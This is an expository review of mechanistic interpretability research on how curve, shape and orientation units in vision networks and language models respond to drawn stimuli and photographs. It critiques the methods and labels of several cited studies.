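Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied ten curve neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1. They expected to need a week to understand the network's curve neurons, but spent months on them. They did most of the manual work on neuron 379, written 3b:379, which they tested on drawings and on a large hand-labelled sample of photographs. The results from the drawings and the photographs disagree on some points.

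### The response map of 3b:379

Photographs that strongly excited the curve neurons suggested that orientation and curvature mattered most, so Cammarata and colleagues drew arcs that varied in both. The best arcs raised neuron 3b:379's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. They had about the same orientation and curvature as the curve in an image the researchers had optimised to excite the neuron.

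On a heat map of the responses, the active region is roughly a triangle, because nearly straight curves excite the neuron only within a narrow range of orientations, while tight curves excite it over a wide range. An arc with length $L$ and radius $r$ turns through an angle of $L/r$ radians. If 60 pixels of the curve fit into the receptive field, the curve turns by about 29 degrees when the radius is 120 pixels and by about 57 degrees when it is 60. Some part of the tighter arc therefore runs in the neuron's preferred direction over a wider range of rotations, and rotating a full circle has no effect.

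A curve neuron therefore has no single tuning width. Tight arcs give a wider orientation tuning curve than shallow arcs do for the same neuron, so a bandwidth means little unless the arc's radius is reported with it.

At the narrow end of the triangle, the arcs become straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius. The neuron still responds weakly to edges in the right orientation, because curve neurons receive positive weights from earlier neurons that respond to lines and short curves along the tangent of the preferred curve. Suppose a curve neuron sums three line neurons placed along an arc, which prefer tilts of 30, 0 and −30 degrees. Each responds at 1 to its preferred tilt, at 0.5 to a line 30 degrees off and at 0 to a line 60 degrees off. The arc gives a total of 3. A level edge gives 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2, ignoring that it slightly misses the ends of the arc, and an edge tilted by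 30 degrees gives 1.5. If the neuron then subtracts 1.5 and applies a ReLU, it responds at 1.5 to the arc, 0.5 to the level edge and 0 to the tilted one. This method of detecting curves therefore produces a weak response to edges, which need not be a second function of the neuron.

Cammarata and colleagues also tested angles as an alternative to arcs, and the response map showed two thin bands instead of the filled triangle that arcs produced. Each band marks the orientations at which one side of the angle lies along the tangent of the preferred curve. The response is strongest where the bands meet, because the angle looks most like the preferred curve there. Each time the researchers rounded the corner further, the peak response rose and the space between the bands filled in more. A neuron that detected only lines at the right tilt would not be expected to respond more as the corner became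 rounder.

Cammarata and colleagues also varied colour and drew filled shapes as well as bare lines, but these changes had little effect on the curve neurons' responses. The neurons were sensitive to tiny changes in a drawn curve, which appear as wispy streaks in the triangle on the heat map. Cammarata and colleagues call the neurons fragile for this reason and found the same problem in much simpler neurons in the network's second layer. They varied only two properties, and they suspect that changes to individual pixels could have far worse effects. This sensitivity is a good reason to average over neighbouring settings when ranking units.

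### What the photographs add

Tests with drawings can't rule out responses to things that nobody drew, so Cammarata sorted more than 800 natural images by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. An image counted as a "curve" if it had a curve of about the right orientation across most of its width, or as an "imperfect curve" if that curve had a significant defect, such as being too flat. The other labels were "opposing curve", for curves more than 45 degrees off, and "unrelated", for images without a curve.

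The sample contained the same number of images from each 100-unit band of activation, so that rare strong responses were as well represented as common weak ones. The labels separated cleanly by activation. Images that strongly excited the neuron were curves, and those that inhibited it most tended to contain curves of the wrong orientation.

The results look different when each activation band is weighted by how often it occurs. The neuron's average activation before the ReLU is about −200, and it fires in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly. Most of the images that Cammarata had labelled as curves made the neuron fire weakly or not at all. That can happen even if the neuron is very selective. Suppose that one image in 1,000 excites it strongly and that nearly all such images show curves, while 900 in 1,000 leave it silent and 1 per cent of those are labelled as curves. There would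 then be about nine labelled curves among the silent cases for every one among the strong ones. Some of the nine might be labelling errors, since even a small error rate would produce many errors across so many silent cases. For this reason, Cammarata and colleagues did not calculate what share of all curves the neuron detects.

They instead weighted each activation by its size, so that a value $x$ with probability $p(x)$ counts as $x\,p(x)$. These products sum to the neuron's average output, and curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of it. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Labelling errors were certainly a problem, because after looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was real. A visualisation of the inputs that had driven the neuron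 then showed subtle curves in many of the images without a curve label.

I would not count this visualisation as an independent check, though.

It displays the contributions of neurons in the layer below, many of which respond to curves themselves, so it could show a curve where the photograph has none. The labels also came from one person, an author of the study, and cover one neuron out of ten. The 55 per cent is compatible with either a nearly pure curve detector or one with a modest second function.

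### The rest of the family

Cammarata and colleagues compared the ten neurons by plotting their responses to drawn curves around a circle, with one direction for each orientation. Each neuron responds to one continuous range of orientations, and where one stops responding another usually starts. The plot has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Neurons that respond to curves at two different orientations partly fill these gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) found dictionary features that fill more of them. *Structuring Sparsity* treats all these units as fragments of one continuous representation of orientation. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) repeats the circular plot for features of a transformer.

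Curve neurons also occur in the two layers before 3b and in the layer after it. Many of the earlier ones respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from their preferred orientation, unlike the neurons in 3b. In the later layer, 4a, drawings were a poor guide to at least one neuron. On drawn curves, 4a:406 looked like a detector of upward-facing curves with unexplained extra responses at two other angles, and an experimenter with only the drawings might have called it polysemantic. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so Cammarata and colleagues preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

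### Curve neurons made by hand

Testing a neuron on a range of drawings shows what it does, but not how. In a follow-up, *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (January 2021) worked out from the network's weights how it detects curves, then used the same method to build their own curve neurons. The first stage detects small oriented patterns, later stages combine these into lines and short curves, and the last stage combines those into longer curves. Each stage contains rotated copies of roughly the same neuron, so understanding one largely explains the rest.

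Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes the rebuilding as a "clean room" exercise, in which a person set the weights without looking at the originals. A small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The result has about 50,000 parameters, and its curve neurons respond much like the original neurons to drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations.

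The handmade neurons are good evidence that the proposed method can produce the trained neurons' responses to the drawings. The method doesn't account for everything the trained neurons do, because the handmade ones cope less well than they do with changes in colour and texture. Some of the trained weights must therefore serve a purpose that a sweep of plain arcs barely tests.

### Closed shapes and a model of their outlines

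Cammarata and colleagues began with neurons that already looked like curve detectors. Two years earlier, Pospisil and colleagues had tested every distinct unit in AlexNet, without preselecting candidates, using the same 362 images, made by rotating 51 closed shapes. The shapes were white on black and at most 32 pixels wide in an image 227 pixels wide, small enough to move around within the receptive fields of all layers but the first.

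Ranking units by their favourite shape would not have said much, because each shape has several corners, bulges and dents. Pospisil and colleagues instead described each shape as a list of boundary pieces. Each piece has a curvature $c$, from −1 for a sharp dent to +1 for a sharp point, and an angular position $a$, which is its direction from the centre of the shape. A model from earlier work on monkeys then predicts a unit's response to shape $i$:

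$$R_i=k\,\max_j\left[\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c_{i,j}-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a_{i,j}-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)\right]$$

The index $j$ runs over the pieces of the boundary. The unit's preferred curvature is $\mu_c$ and its preferred position is $\mu_a$, while $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_a$ set how broadly it is tuned around those values, and $k$ sets the scale. Because the formula takes the maximum over the pieces, only the best-matching piece affects the predicted response. Unit 113 of the second convolutional layer (Conv2-113) prefers sharp points at the upper left, with a $\sigma_a$ of about 23 degrees. If a shape's point turns 45 degrees away from the preferred position, its predicted contribution falls to 15 per cent of the maximum.

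For each unit, the researchers tried 16 values of each of the four tuning parameters, or 65,536 combinations, and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with the unit's real responses. The fits improved only modestly from the second layer to much deeper ones. They were worse in the first layer, but only because the shapes were too big for its receptive fields. In a version of AlexNet with random weights, 14 per cent of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none matched the best units of the trained network.

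### The same shapes in other places

A good fit at the centre of the receptive field says nothing about the rest of it. The model describes a boundary piece by its place on the object, so a unit that follows the model should prefer the same shapes wherever they appear. Pospisil and colleagues moved the whole set sideways in steps of two pixels over a span of 100 pixels and recorded the responses at each position. They summarised the agreement between positions in one number, called translation invariance:

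$$\mathrm{TI}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(p_i,p_j)}{\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{SD}(p_i)\,\mathrm{SD}(p_j)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the list of responses to all the shapes at position $i$, Cov is the covariance and SD is the standard deviation. With two positions, the score is the ordinary correlation. With more than two, positions where the unit barely responds count for less than they would in a simple average of correlations. A unit scores 1 if its response pattern stays the same across positions apart from its overall strength, and 0 if the patterns at different positions are unrelated.

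Conv2-113 shows why the extra test matters. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded at 87 per cent of its maximum overall strength, but its responses had close to zero correlation with those at the centre, meaning that it now responded to different shapes. Photographs helped to explain this by showing that the unit responds best to lines of one orientation, whether they belong to the edge of an object or to a texture. At the centre of the field, only shapes that taper to a point at the upper left place a long contour where it activates the unit. The label "sharp point at the upper left" is therefore wrong, although it accurately summarises the unit's responses to centred shapes.

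Invariance increased much more with depth than fit quality did. Only the last four of AlexNet's eight layers had a median invariance close to or above that of the 39 monkey neurons used for comparison. Invariance scores for vertical and horizontal shifts were similar, with a correlation of 0.79.

The reviewers for *eLife*, which published the paper, found none of these results surprising. They argued that convolutional networks are position-invariant by design because they apply the same weights everywhere. They also thought that a network and a brain that had both learned from natural images would inevitably develop similar representations. Pospisil and colleagues replied that the untrained network had the same design but was far less invariant. In its last three layers, few units were more invariant than the median trained unit in the same layer.

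The reply on invariance is convincing. Sharing weights guarantees that when a shape moves, a neighbouring copy of the unit will respond to it as the first copy did, but not that the first copy will keep preferring the same shapes when they appear in a different part of its field. On the broader objection, Pospisil and colleagues pointed out that the monkeys had grown up in an animal colony and had never seen most of the things in AlexNet's training photographs. They added that if the network had differed from the brain, critics could have called that unsurprising too. This is fair, but whether the result was predictable doesn't affect whether the labels are right.

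### When a good fit gives a poor label

Pospisil and colleagues picked the ten units in each layer that combined a good fit with high invariance, then looked at which of 50,000 photographs activated them most. The table lists some of these units with the correlation between each unit's responses and the model's predictions.

| Unit | Fit to model | Invariance | Photographs that excite it most |
|---|---|---|---|
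| Conv2-113 | 0.76 | 0.70 | Lines of one orientation |
| Conv3-156 | 0.67 | 0.79 | Lower borders of light objects, especially dog paws |
| Conv4-203 | 0.71 | 0.77 | Vehicle wheels |
| Conv5-144 | 0.65 | 0.89 | Wolf ears and steeples |
| FC7-3591 | 0.78 | 0.91 | Starfish and upright, rabbit-like ears |
| FC8-271 | 0.73 | 0.91 | Red wolves |

The last row is a useful test because we know the right label for the unit. FC8-271 is an output unit trained to respond to red wolves. Under the model, it prefers a slight dent near the top of a shape, which resembles the outline of the gap between two upright ears. The test shapes therefore revealed a real property of the unit, but an experimenter who had only those shapes would have labeled it a dent detector, with excellent scores to support the label.

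In layers Conv2 to Conv4, the best photograph excited the selected units about twice as much as the best shape. It excited them four to five times as much in the two layers before the output layer, and more than eight times as much in the output layer. Some of this gap is expected, because the highest response to 50,000 photographs will usually exceed the highest response to 362 shapes. But every layer received the same two sets of images, so the difference in number can't easily explain why the ratio grows. Pospisil and colleagues concluded that the deep units depend on texture, colour and other properties as well as shape, and they recommend the middle layers as the best place to study boundary tuning.

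Using white shapes on a black background also affected which units the researchers found. Many of the selected units preferred bright regions with rounded borders, and the researchers assume that black shapes on white would have led them to find more units that prefer dark ones.

### A circle detector taken apart

Several of the well-fitted units in AlexNet's middle layers seemed to respond to whole circles, but the boundary model can't confirm this. For one such unit, Conv3-334, $\sigma_a$ is 171 degrees, so a boundary piece of the right curvature on the far side of the shape still yields 57 per cent of the maximum predicted response. A circle has such pieces all the way round, but the prediction depends only on the best one, so it would be the same for a shape with a single rounded side in the right place.

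Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, investigated whether conv4:53, a channel in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer, assembles circles from simpler parts. The photographs that activated it most and an image optimised to activate it both suggested that it detected concentric circles. (They used a different version of AlexNet from Pospisil's, so the channel numbers don't match. Channel 161 of the fifth layer responds to the tops of white dog heads in Pospisil's version and to monkey faces and written text in theirs.) *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* shows a precedent, a circle unit that receives input from earlier curve units and a more primitive circle unit.

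Their drawings were quarter circles that varied in radius and rotation, scaled to fit the receptive field of the unit at the centre of the grid. Most of them excited it, though the response rose and fell regularly with both properties. Hamblin and colleagues then picked one arc that produced a high response and looked for the smallest part of the network that could reproduce it. They did this by scoring kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one channel to another:

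$$S=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}\right|$$

The values $a_{h,w}$ are the kernel's contributions at each point of a grid with height $H$ and width $W$, and $f$ is the activation to be preserved. Multiplying a contribution by the gradient estimates how much $f$ would change if that contribution were zero. The researchers kept the kernels with the highest scores and set the rest to zero, without retraining. They call what remains a subcircuit.

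When shown all the arcs, this reduced network still responded to arcs of different sizes at the chosen rotation but no longer responded to arcs at other rotations. A second subcircuit, built for an arc at a different rotation, behaved the same way. The two subcircuits shared less than a tenth of their combined kernels. So the channel appears to use largely separate kernels for different stretches of a circle and the same kernels for large and small versions of one stretch.

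Corners inhibited the channel at every size and rotation. One might have expected them to excite it weakly, as angles did with 3b:379, because the sides of a right angle are tangent to a matching quarter circle at its two ends. The inhibition is better evidence of selectivity than a weak positive response would have been, since it suggests that the network actively suppresses the channel when a corner appears.

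It is less clear that corners themselves cause the inhibition. A subcircuit built for one corner also preserved the inhibition by the same corner turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Hamblin and colleagues suggest that this is because turning a corner by 90 degrees gives the same figure as sliding one of its sides to a new position, and a convolutional network detects a line wherever it lies. The inhibition may therefore come from any two perpendicular lines, whether or not they meet. Testing a drawing of a cross, or of two lines with a gap between them, would help to decide whether the lines must form a corner.

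These drawings are also not enough evidence to say that the unit detects circles. A unit that responded to any arc at any rotation, with no preference for complete circles, would produce much the same map. Telling the two apart would require comparing responses to full circles with responses to isolated arcs and to the same arcs rearranged so that they no longer form a closed shape.

Hamblin and colleagues used the same method on a channel that responds to terrier faces and metal cylinders. Separate subcircuits preserved the two responses, which they took as evidence that the channel combines distinct computations rather than responding to some hidden feature that terriers and cylinders share. When they divided the mixed images at random as a control, the resulting subcircuits overlapped heavily, so the method doesn't split every set of images. But it did split the circle detector, whose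 arcs most people would call parts of one concept. Separate subcircuits can therefore mean that a unit is polysemantic or that it detects one shape made of several parts, and someone still has to judge whether the parts belong together.

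## Controlled stimuli shown to transformers and sparse autoencoders

InceptionV1 might use combinations of neurons to represent curves that fall in the gaps between its ten curve neurons, and testing one neuron at a time would miss these combinations. To look for them, Gorton trained SAEs on InceptionV1's early layers, which no earlier study had done, and tested the resulting dictionary features on the same drawn curves.

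### Features that fill the gaps

Gorton trained SAEs on five layers, the last of which, 3b, contains the ten curve neurons. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many entries as the activation vectors, and training used 5 billion activations from the network's training photographs. Because most positions in a photograph show background and barely activate the network, Gorton sampled strongly active positions more often. In 3b, the SAE covered only one of the parallel branches, the one with 5×5 kernels, which contains most of the curve neurons.

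Some features had almost the same response maps as known curve neurons. Others responded to drawn curves at orientations that no neuron covered, filling several gaps in the circular plot. The plot measures responses in standard deviations, which makes peaks look higher for units that rarely fire, so the heights of feature and neuron peaks can't be compared. The claim that features fill gaps depends instead on the orientations of the peaks, which are comparable.

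A sparse autoencoder feature can fill a gap between the curve orientations that neurons prefer without being a separate detector that had been hidden. Suppose two neurons prefer curves 30 degrees apart. Each has an activation of 1 for its preferred curve, 0.7 for the curve halfway between them and 0 for the other neuron's preferred curve. Their activations sum to 1.4 for the halfway curve and 1 for the other two. An encoder that adds the activations, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU therefore produces a feature that responds only to the halfway curve. The feature describes the activations accurately, but a different dictionary could have divided the same range of orientations at other places. *Structuring Sparsity* interprets Gorton's result this way.

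Gorton also decomposed neuron 359 of layer 3b, one of the "double curve" neurons that respond to curves at two very different orientations, mainly into three features. Two each detected a single curve, and the third was also a double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the SAE had failed, and trained two more SAEs with a larger $\lambda$, the weight on the penalty for active features. As $\lambda$ rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and the maximum activations of the single-curve features grew.

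That trend fits the suspicion, but a larger penalty would push in this direction anyway. Suppose a left-hand curve produces an activation of 3 on neuron 359 and 4 on another neuron. An SAE can reconstruct the pair with one feature per neuron, at a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, or with a single feature along their combined direction, at a penalty of 5. The single feature has the lower penalty for any two positive activations. Raising $\lambda$ therefore favours a dedicated feature for each common pattern, whether or not later layers treat the shared part as a signal of its own.

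Neuron 376 of the same layer responds to boundaries, and more strongly when there is fur on one side. The SAE appeared to split it into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. Testing with only drawn edges would have made the neuron look like a plain boundary detector.

Gorton called the paper a very early report and offered examples without a systematic count. In a revised version, Gorton trained an SAE on all branches of 3b together and found that many features were spread across branches, so the original SAE must have missed some. Curve features were among the most concentrated, with up to about 80 per cent of a feature's positive weight on the one branch, so this problem probably affects the curve results least.

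Curve neurons respond weakly to straight edges, so a test that separates curves from lines without more drawings would be useful. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trained a dictionary to take a layer's activations on one photograph and predict its activations on 32 versions of that photograph (16 rotations, with and without mirroring). Each feature has 32 blocks of weights, one per version, and comparing the blocks shows which rotations leave the feature the same. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn. A line feature also matched after half a turn, as expected, since a line looks the same upside down.

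Drawn curves would probably be less informative in the next five layers. Using photographs and optimised images, Bozoukov (2025) found features there for animals in particular poses and for animal body parts (*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*).

### Gratings shown to vision transformers

The design of a vision transformer doesn't confine early units to small patches of the image, so its units may not become tuned to orientation. Mohan and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with their 720 gratings. They recorded activations at nine relative depths (0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.75, 0.9 and 1), where 0 is the first transformer layer and 1 the last, so that they could compare a 12-layer model with a 40-layer one.

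Mohan and colleagues used three kinds of unit for different purposes. They used coordinates of the residual stream as a baseline that assumes little about how the network stores orientation. They used neurons only to follow one network through training, because a neuron keeps its identity from one checkpoint to the next. They used dictionary features to count selective units in fully trained models. Their main comparison of models is a similarity score that does not use individual units.

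For the similarity score, they average the raw activations over the image's patches, which gives one vector $a_i$ for each grating $i$. They then compute two distances for every pair of gratings:

$$D^{\text{act}}_{ij}=1-\frac{a_i\cdot a_j}{\|a_i\|\,\|a_j\|},\qquad D^{\text{orient}}_{ij}=\frac{\Delta(\theta_i,\theta_j)}{90^\circ}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the smaller angle between the two orientations, which is never more than 90 degrees. The score is the correlation between the two distances over all 258,840 pairs. It is high when gratings with similar orientations produce similar activations. Rotating the axes of the residual stream doesn't change the score.

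The table gives the result for each training method.

| Training task | Model | Similarity score from first layer to last |
|---|---|---|
| Match images to captions | OpenCLIP | Rises, then falls |
| Predict category labels | DeiT III | Rises, then falls |
| Match another copy of the network on altered views | DINOv2, DINOv3 | Stays high to a depth of about 0.6 |
| Rebuild hidden patches | MAE | Still rising at the last layer |
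| Predict the next piece of the input | AIMv2 | Collapses by a depth of 0.1 |

A layer can have a low score and still encode orientation. Mohan and colleagues trained a linear readout to recover each grating's orientation from the same vectors $a_i$, and it explained more than 95 per cent of the variance in every layer of every model tested, including layers where the score had fallen. The gratings also differ in frequency and phase. If those differences dominate the distances between activations, the score drops even though orientation is as easy to read out as before.

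The count of selective dictionary features followed a similar pattern. Early layers had the largest share. AIMv2 lost its selective features earliest, and MAE kept the most in its deep layers. DINOv3 had more selective features than DINOv2, but they were more broadly tuned. At some depths fewer than 20 features passed the permutation test, although about 102 should pass by chance. The most likely explanation is that most features at those depths didn't respond to gratings, since a feature that doesn't respond can't pass.

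These counts depend on the dictionaries, which were small and quick to train. Mohan and colleagues fitted one to each model and depth, using about 2 million training samples drawn repeatedly from 256 photographs. They rotated each photograph at random because ordinary photographs contain more horizontal and vertical edges than slanted ones, and this imbalance might have carried over into the dictionaries. They used the same $\lambda$ throughout to make the counts comparable. But if one model's activations are ten times larger than another's, its squared errors are 100 times larger and its penalty only ten times larger, so the same $\lambda$ has a tenth of the relative effect. Unless the activations are first put on a common scale, using the same $\lambda$ doesn't produce equally sparse dictionaries, which could explain some of the differences between models.

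The selective features typically had half-widths of 15 to 40 degrees, which Mohan and colleagues compare to those of cells in the primary visual cortex. I find this less striking than it sounds, because for the bell-shaped function they fitted, the range covers everything from a narrow peak to a broad, shallow bump over most of the circle ($\kappa$ from about 5.2 down to 0.84). They also didn't report widths for an untrained network, so we can't attribute the match to training.

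### Which differences matter

Mohan and colleagues conclude that training method affects orientation coding more than data or architecture does. To check the role of data, they compared OpenCLIP with MetaCLIP, which uses the same training objective on different images, and with SigLIP 2, which differs in data, objective and patch size. This check covers only models trained on captions. Models from the other methods differ in more than their objective, and the main comparison has one large model per method apart from the DINO pair, so the effect attributed to training method may combine the effects of several differences.

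Mohan and colleagues also compared model sizes from about 22 million to over a billion parameters. In every family but AIMv2, the similarity curves of small and large models overlapped almost exactly when plotted against relative depth. AIMv2 has 24 layers at every size and grows only in width. They therefore suggest that adding layers preserves the code at a given relative depth, while adding width changes it.

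The paper's list of models counts against this explanation. The small and base versions of DeiT III both have 12 layers, but the base version has about four times as many parameters, so it must be wider. The same is true of DINOv2. Yet the curves overlap in both families, so something else about AIMv2 must be at least partly responsible.

The study tracked the neurons of one large OpenCLIP model across its saved training checkpoints and compared them with a randomly initialised copy, since random weights alone make some neurons selective. Training raised the share of selective neurons above the untrained level in the early and middle layers and lowered it in the deep ones. The earliest layers, which were the most selective, stabilised very early in training, while the deeper ones kept losing selectivity. A selective neuron in a middle layer may therefore have become selective through training,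 but one in a deep layer may be selective because of its initial weights, an effect that training had not yet removed.

Another result supports looking at groups of units. Mohan and colleagues fine-tuned six models from different starting layers and tested which of nine measures, taken before fine-tuning, best predicted the most effective starting layer. The similarity score was the best predictor, ahead of the share of selective features, the average selectivity and the tuning width.

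The study's stated limits are that gratings don't capture how these models handle orientation in natural images, and that it didn't test other basic properties, such as spatial frequency, colour contrast or direction of motion.

### Errors in reading the angle of a line

A year earlier, Bahador (2025), in *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases*, also looked for orientation and colour selectivity in a vision transformer, but measured the model's answers instead of its units. Bahador fine-tuned a standard model, ViT-Base, to report the properties of a drawn line, including its angle. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. The simplest of the four image sets had 50,000 images of white lines 50 pixels long on a noisy black background. The others added variation in length, then width, then colour.

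In all four sets, the error was lowest for lines at 180 degrees, which are horizontal. Bahador relates this to the "oblique effect", the finding that people judge horizontal and vertical lines more accurately than slanted ones. The labelling suggests another cause. Angles ran from 0 to 360 degrees although the lines had no arrowheads, so a line labelled 0 and a line labelled 180 can be the same picture. The model had to output a number from −1 to 1, with 180 degrees in the middle at 0. A model that learned nothing would do best by always outputting 0, which is exactly right for lines labelled 180 and furthest off for those labelled near 0 or 360. Any uncertainty that pulls outputs toward the middle produces the same pattern, even if the model is no better at detecting horizontal lines.

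The labels could also explain why the median error fell from about 30 degrees for the shortest lines to about 1.5 to 2.5 degrees for the longest. Each line had to start far enough from the edge of the image to fit in any direction. A 100-pixel line therefore had to start near the centre, so the end nearer the centre must be the start, which shows the line's direction. Shorter lines could start almost anywhere, so the image often doesn't show which end was the start, and the direction can't be determined from it. By the rules Bahador describes, either end could have been the start for about 86 per cent of 20-pixel lines, just over half of 50-pixel lines and no 100-pixel lines.

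Errors also varied by colour, with a mean of 38 degrees for blue lines and 27 for orange ones. Bahador grouped the colours by their errors and found the groups similar to human colour categories. But blue contrasts less with black than orange or white does, so contrast may explain the difference just as well as hue. The medians were much closer, at 7.2 and 5.3 degrees, so a minority of very large errors accounts for most of the gap between the means.

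Bahador's one claim about parts of the network is that three attention heads (parallel parts of the attention step) in one layer picked out edges both in this task and in an earlier one with images of sound. Both models started from ViT-Base, whose weights LoRA leaves unchanged, so the agreement suggests that the heads already picked out edges before fine-tuning. It doesn't show that a separately trained network would develop the same behaviour.

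### A ranking that prefers mixed units

The line study measured no tuning of single units. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, did rank units, in the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They drew 500 images, each with one to five objects, varying five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each of 24,576 units, they took the 30 images with the highest activation and counted how often each of the 16 attributes appeared in them. If attribute $i$ makes up a share $a_i$ of the count, the unit's score is the entropy

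$$-\sum_{i=1}^{16}a_i\log a_i$$

which is low when a few attributes dominate. Units with the lowest entropy ranked as the most selective. One of the units they highlight, number 563 in layer 16, responded to circles, squares and the colour pink, which they took as strong evidence of superposition.

The score itself favours such units. Every object has a shape, a colour and a position, so attributes never occur alone. If a unit responds only to circles, and its top images each contain one circle, then circles make up a third of the attribute count. With the rest spread evenly over colours and positions, the entropy is 3.22 bits. A unit that responds equally to pink circles and pink squares, also at any position, has an entropy of 2.69 bits, so it ranks above the pure circle detector. A search for the lowest entropy will therefore find combinations of attributes even in a network with plenty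 of clean shape detectors. Computing the entropy separately for shape, colour and position would remove the problem.

The choice of units adds another difficulty. The researchers recorded each layer's MLP output after the final weighted sum, which no nonlinearity follows. This output goes straight into the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so a single axis can mix concepts even without superposition.

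Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues then tested whether CLIP has more trouble telling apart pairs of attributes that share units, and reported a weak correlation. Their measure of overlap adds up the two attributes' shares $a_i$ over the 1,000 lowest-entropy units. The total is the same whether the attributes occupy the same units or entirely different ones, so the correlation can't be evidence about overlap.

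### Circles that count as eyes

Because a drawing can be written as text, researchers can show a language model the same shape in different surroundings. In SVG code, each line describes a shape, such as a circle with a given centre, radius and colour. ASCII art builds a picture from typed characters. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2025), a collection of research notes, describes tests of dictionary features on both kinds of drawing. The features came from a middle layer of Claude models ranging from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers removed any comments that named the parts of a picture.

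One feature in Haiku 3.5 responded to the eyes of a smiling face in SVG, to the @ signs used as eyes in an ASCII face, and to descriptions of eyes in several languages. An @ on its own did not activate the feature. Part of the head had to appear above it, though an underscore, a forehead made of slashes and two @ signs were enough. In SVG, a single large circle for the face was enough. When the researchers moved the SVG code for the eyes ahead of the code for the rest of the face, the feature stopped responding, even though the finished drawing still contained a complete face. A language model's activations at one point in a text depend only on the text up to that point, so the parts of the face that came later could not affect the response to the eyes.

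A unit that responds to a circle therefore may not represent circles. An experimenter who had only SVG faces would find that the code activating this feature nearly always described a circle, and might reasonably call it a circle detector. That label is wrong, because the feature doesn't activate on a circle with no face around it and does activate on an eye that isn't a circle. An experimenter who tested only isolated shapes would see no response to circles and might discard the feature as irrelevant to geometry. To avoid both mistakes, experimenters have to test each shape in each type of surroundings, as they would for any other nuisance property.

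The label "eye" is also inexact. In an SVG drawing of a dog, the ears and nose also activated the eye feature, though the eyes activated it most strongly. A feature for mouths and lips responded most to the left jowl. When the researchers moved the mouth and tail curves away from the eyes in the code, the mouth feature instead responded most to the dog's collar, a red rounded rectangle, and kept responding through the bell. They couldn't tell whether the cause was the collar's resemblance to a mouth or its new position close to the eyes. In the code for a dog drawn by a person, the nose came before the eyes and activated no nose feature until the researchers moved it after them.

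The evidence on nuisance properties is mixed. In the simple faces, the eye feature was sensitive to the circles' colour, the drawing's stated width and height, and the number of characters in each ASCII line. The features for the dog seemed resilient to changes in colour and radius. Without a grid of tested values, it is hard to know whether the features differ or whether the dog provided more context to make up for the changes.

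The researchers also subtracted the direction of a "say smile" feature while Sonnet 4.5's base model was drawing. This feature makes the word "smile" more likely to come next, and subtracting it made the model draw a frown. Subtracting less of it produced a straight mouth. Features of this kind worked better than those that respond to a smile in the input, so the feature that best detects a shape may be poor at producing it.

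Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. The notes give examples without counting how often the features respond to the wrong shapes or ranking the features against the rest of the dictionary. The examples establish that context can switch a response to a circle on or off, since one clear case is enough, but it is unknown how common such features are.

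The notes don't establish whether a language model forms some kind of picture before it draws. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) tested eight open-weight models trained only on text and code, using probes, simple readouts trained on a model's activations. The probes recovered a coarse spatial layout before the model had written any drawing code, but only the layout that the prompt implied. Because each probe combines many coordinates, the result locates the layout in the activations as a whole and doesn't attribute it to any one unit.

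## Labels inferred from natural and optimised images, and how they are scored

Tests with drawings start from a shape the experimenter chose. Another method starts from the unit. The experimenter runs a large collection of photographs through the network and names what those that most excite the unit have in common. This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to draw, such as the fur that strengthens one InceptionV1 neuron's response to boundaries. But photographs come with no record of the radius or angle of the curves in them, so they can't be used to plot a tuning curve unless someone measures each curve. A curve in a photograph is also always part of an object, such as a plate or a wheel.

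### Photographs that excite a unit most

Averaging many photographs can help separate a curve from the objects it appears in. For each unit in VGG-M, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, Rafegas and colleagues averaged up to 100 of the image crops that activated it most, giving more weight to those with stronger activations. The average preserves whatever the crops share in the same position. If they show the rims of clocks, plates and wheels, the rim should remain while the rest fades to grey. The averages for the first layer showed oriented edges, and those for the second included bars, blobs and curves. Some units gave only a blur because their crops varied too much. Such a unit may still prefer a shape, since one that responded to circles of every size would also produce a blur.

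Rafegas and colleagues also scored how strongly each unit prefers one of the classifier's categories. The score is $(N-M)/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of crops and $M$ is the smallest number of categories that together supply a set share of the activation. It is 1 when a single category is enough. A unit in the fifth layer scored highly for ladybirds. But the score depends only on the top crops, so a unit could score 1 even if it did not respond to most photographs of ladybirds.

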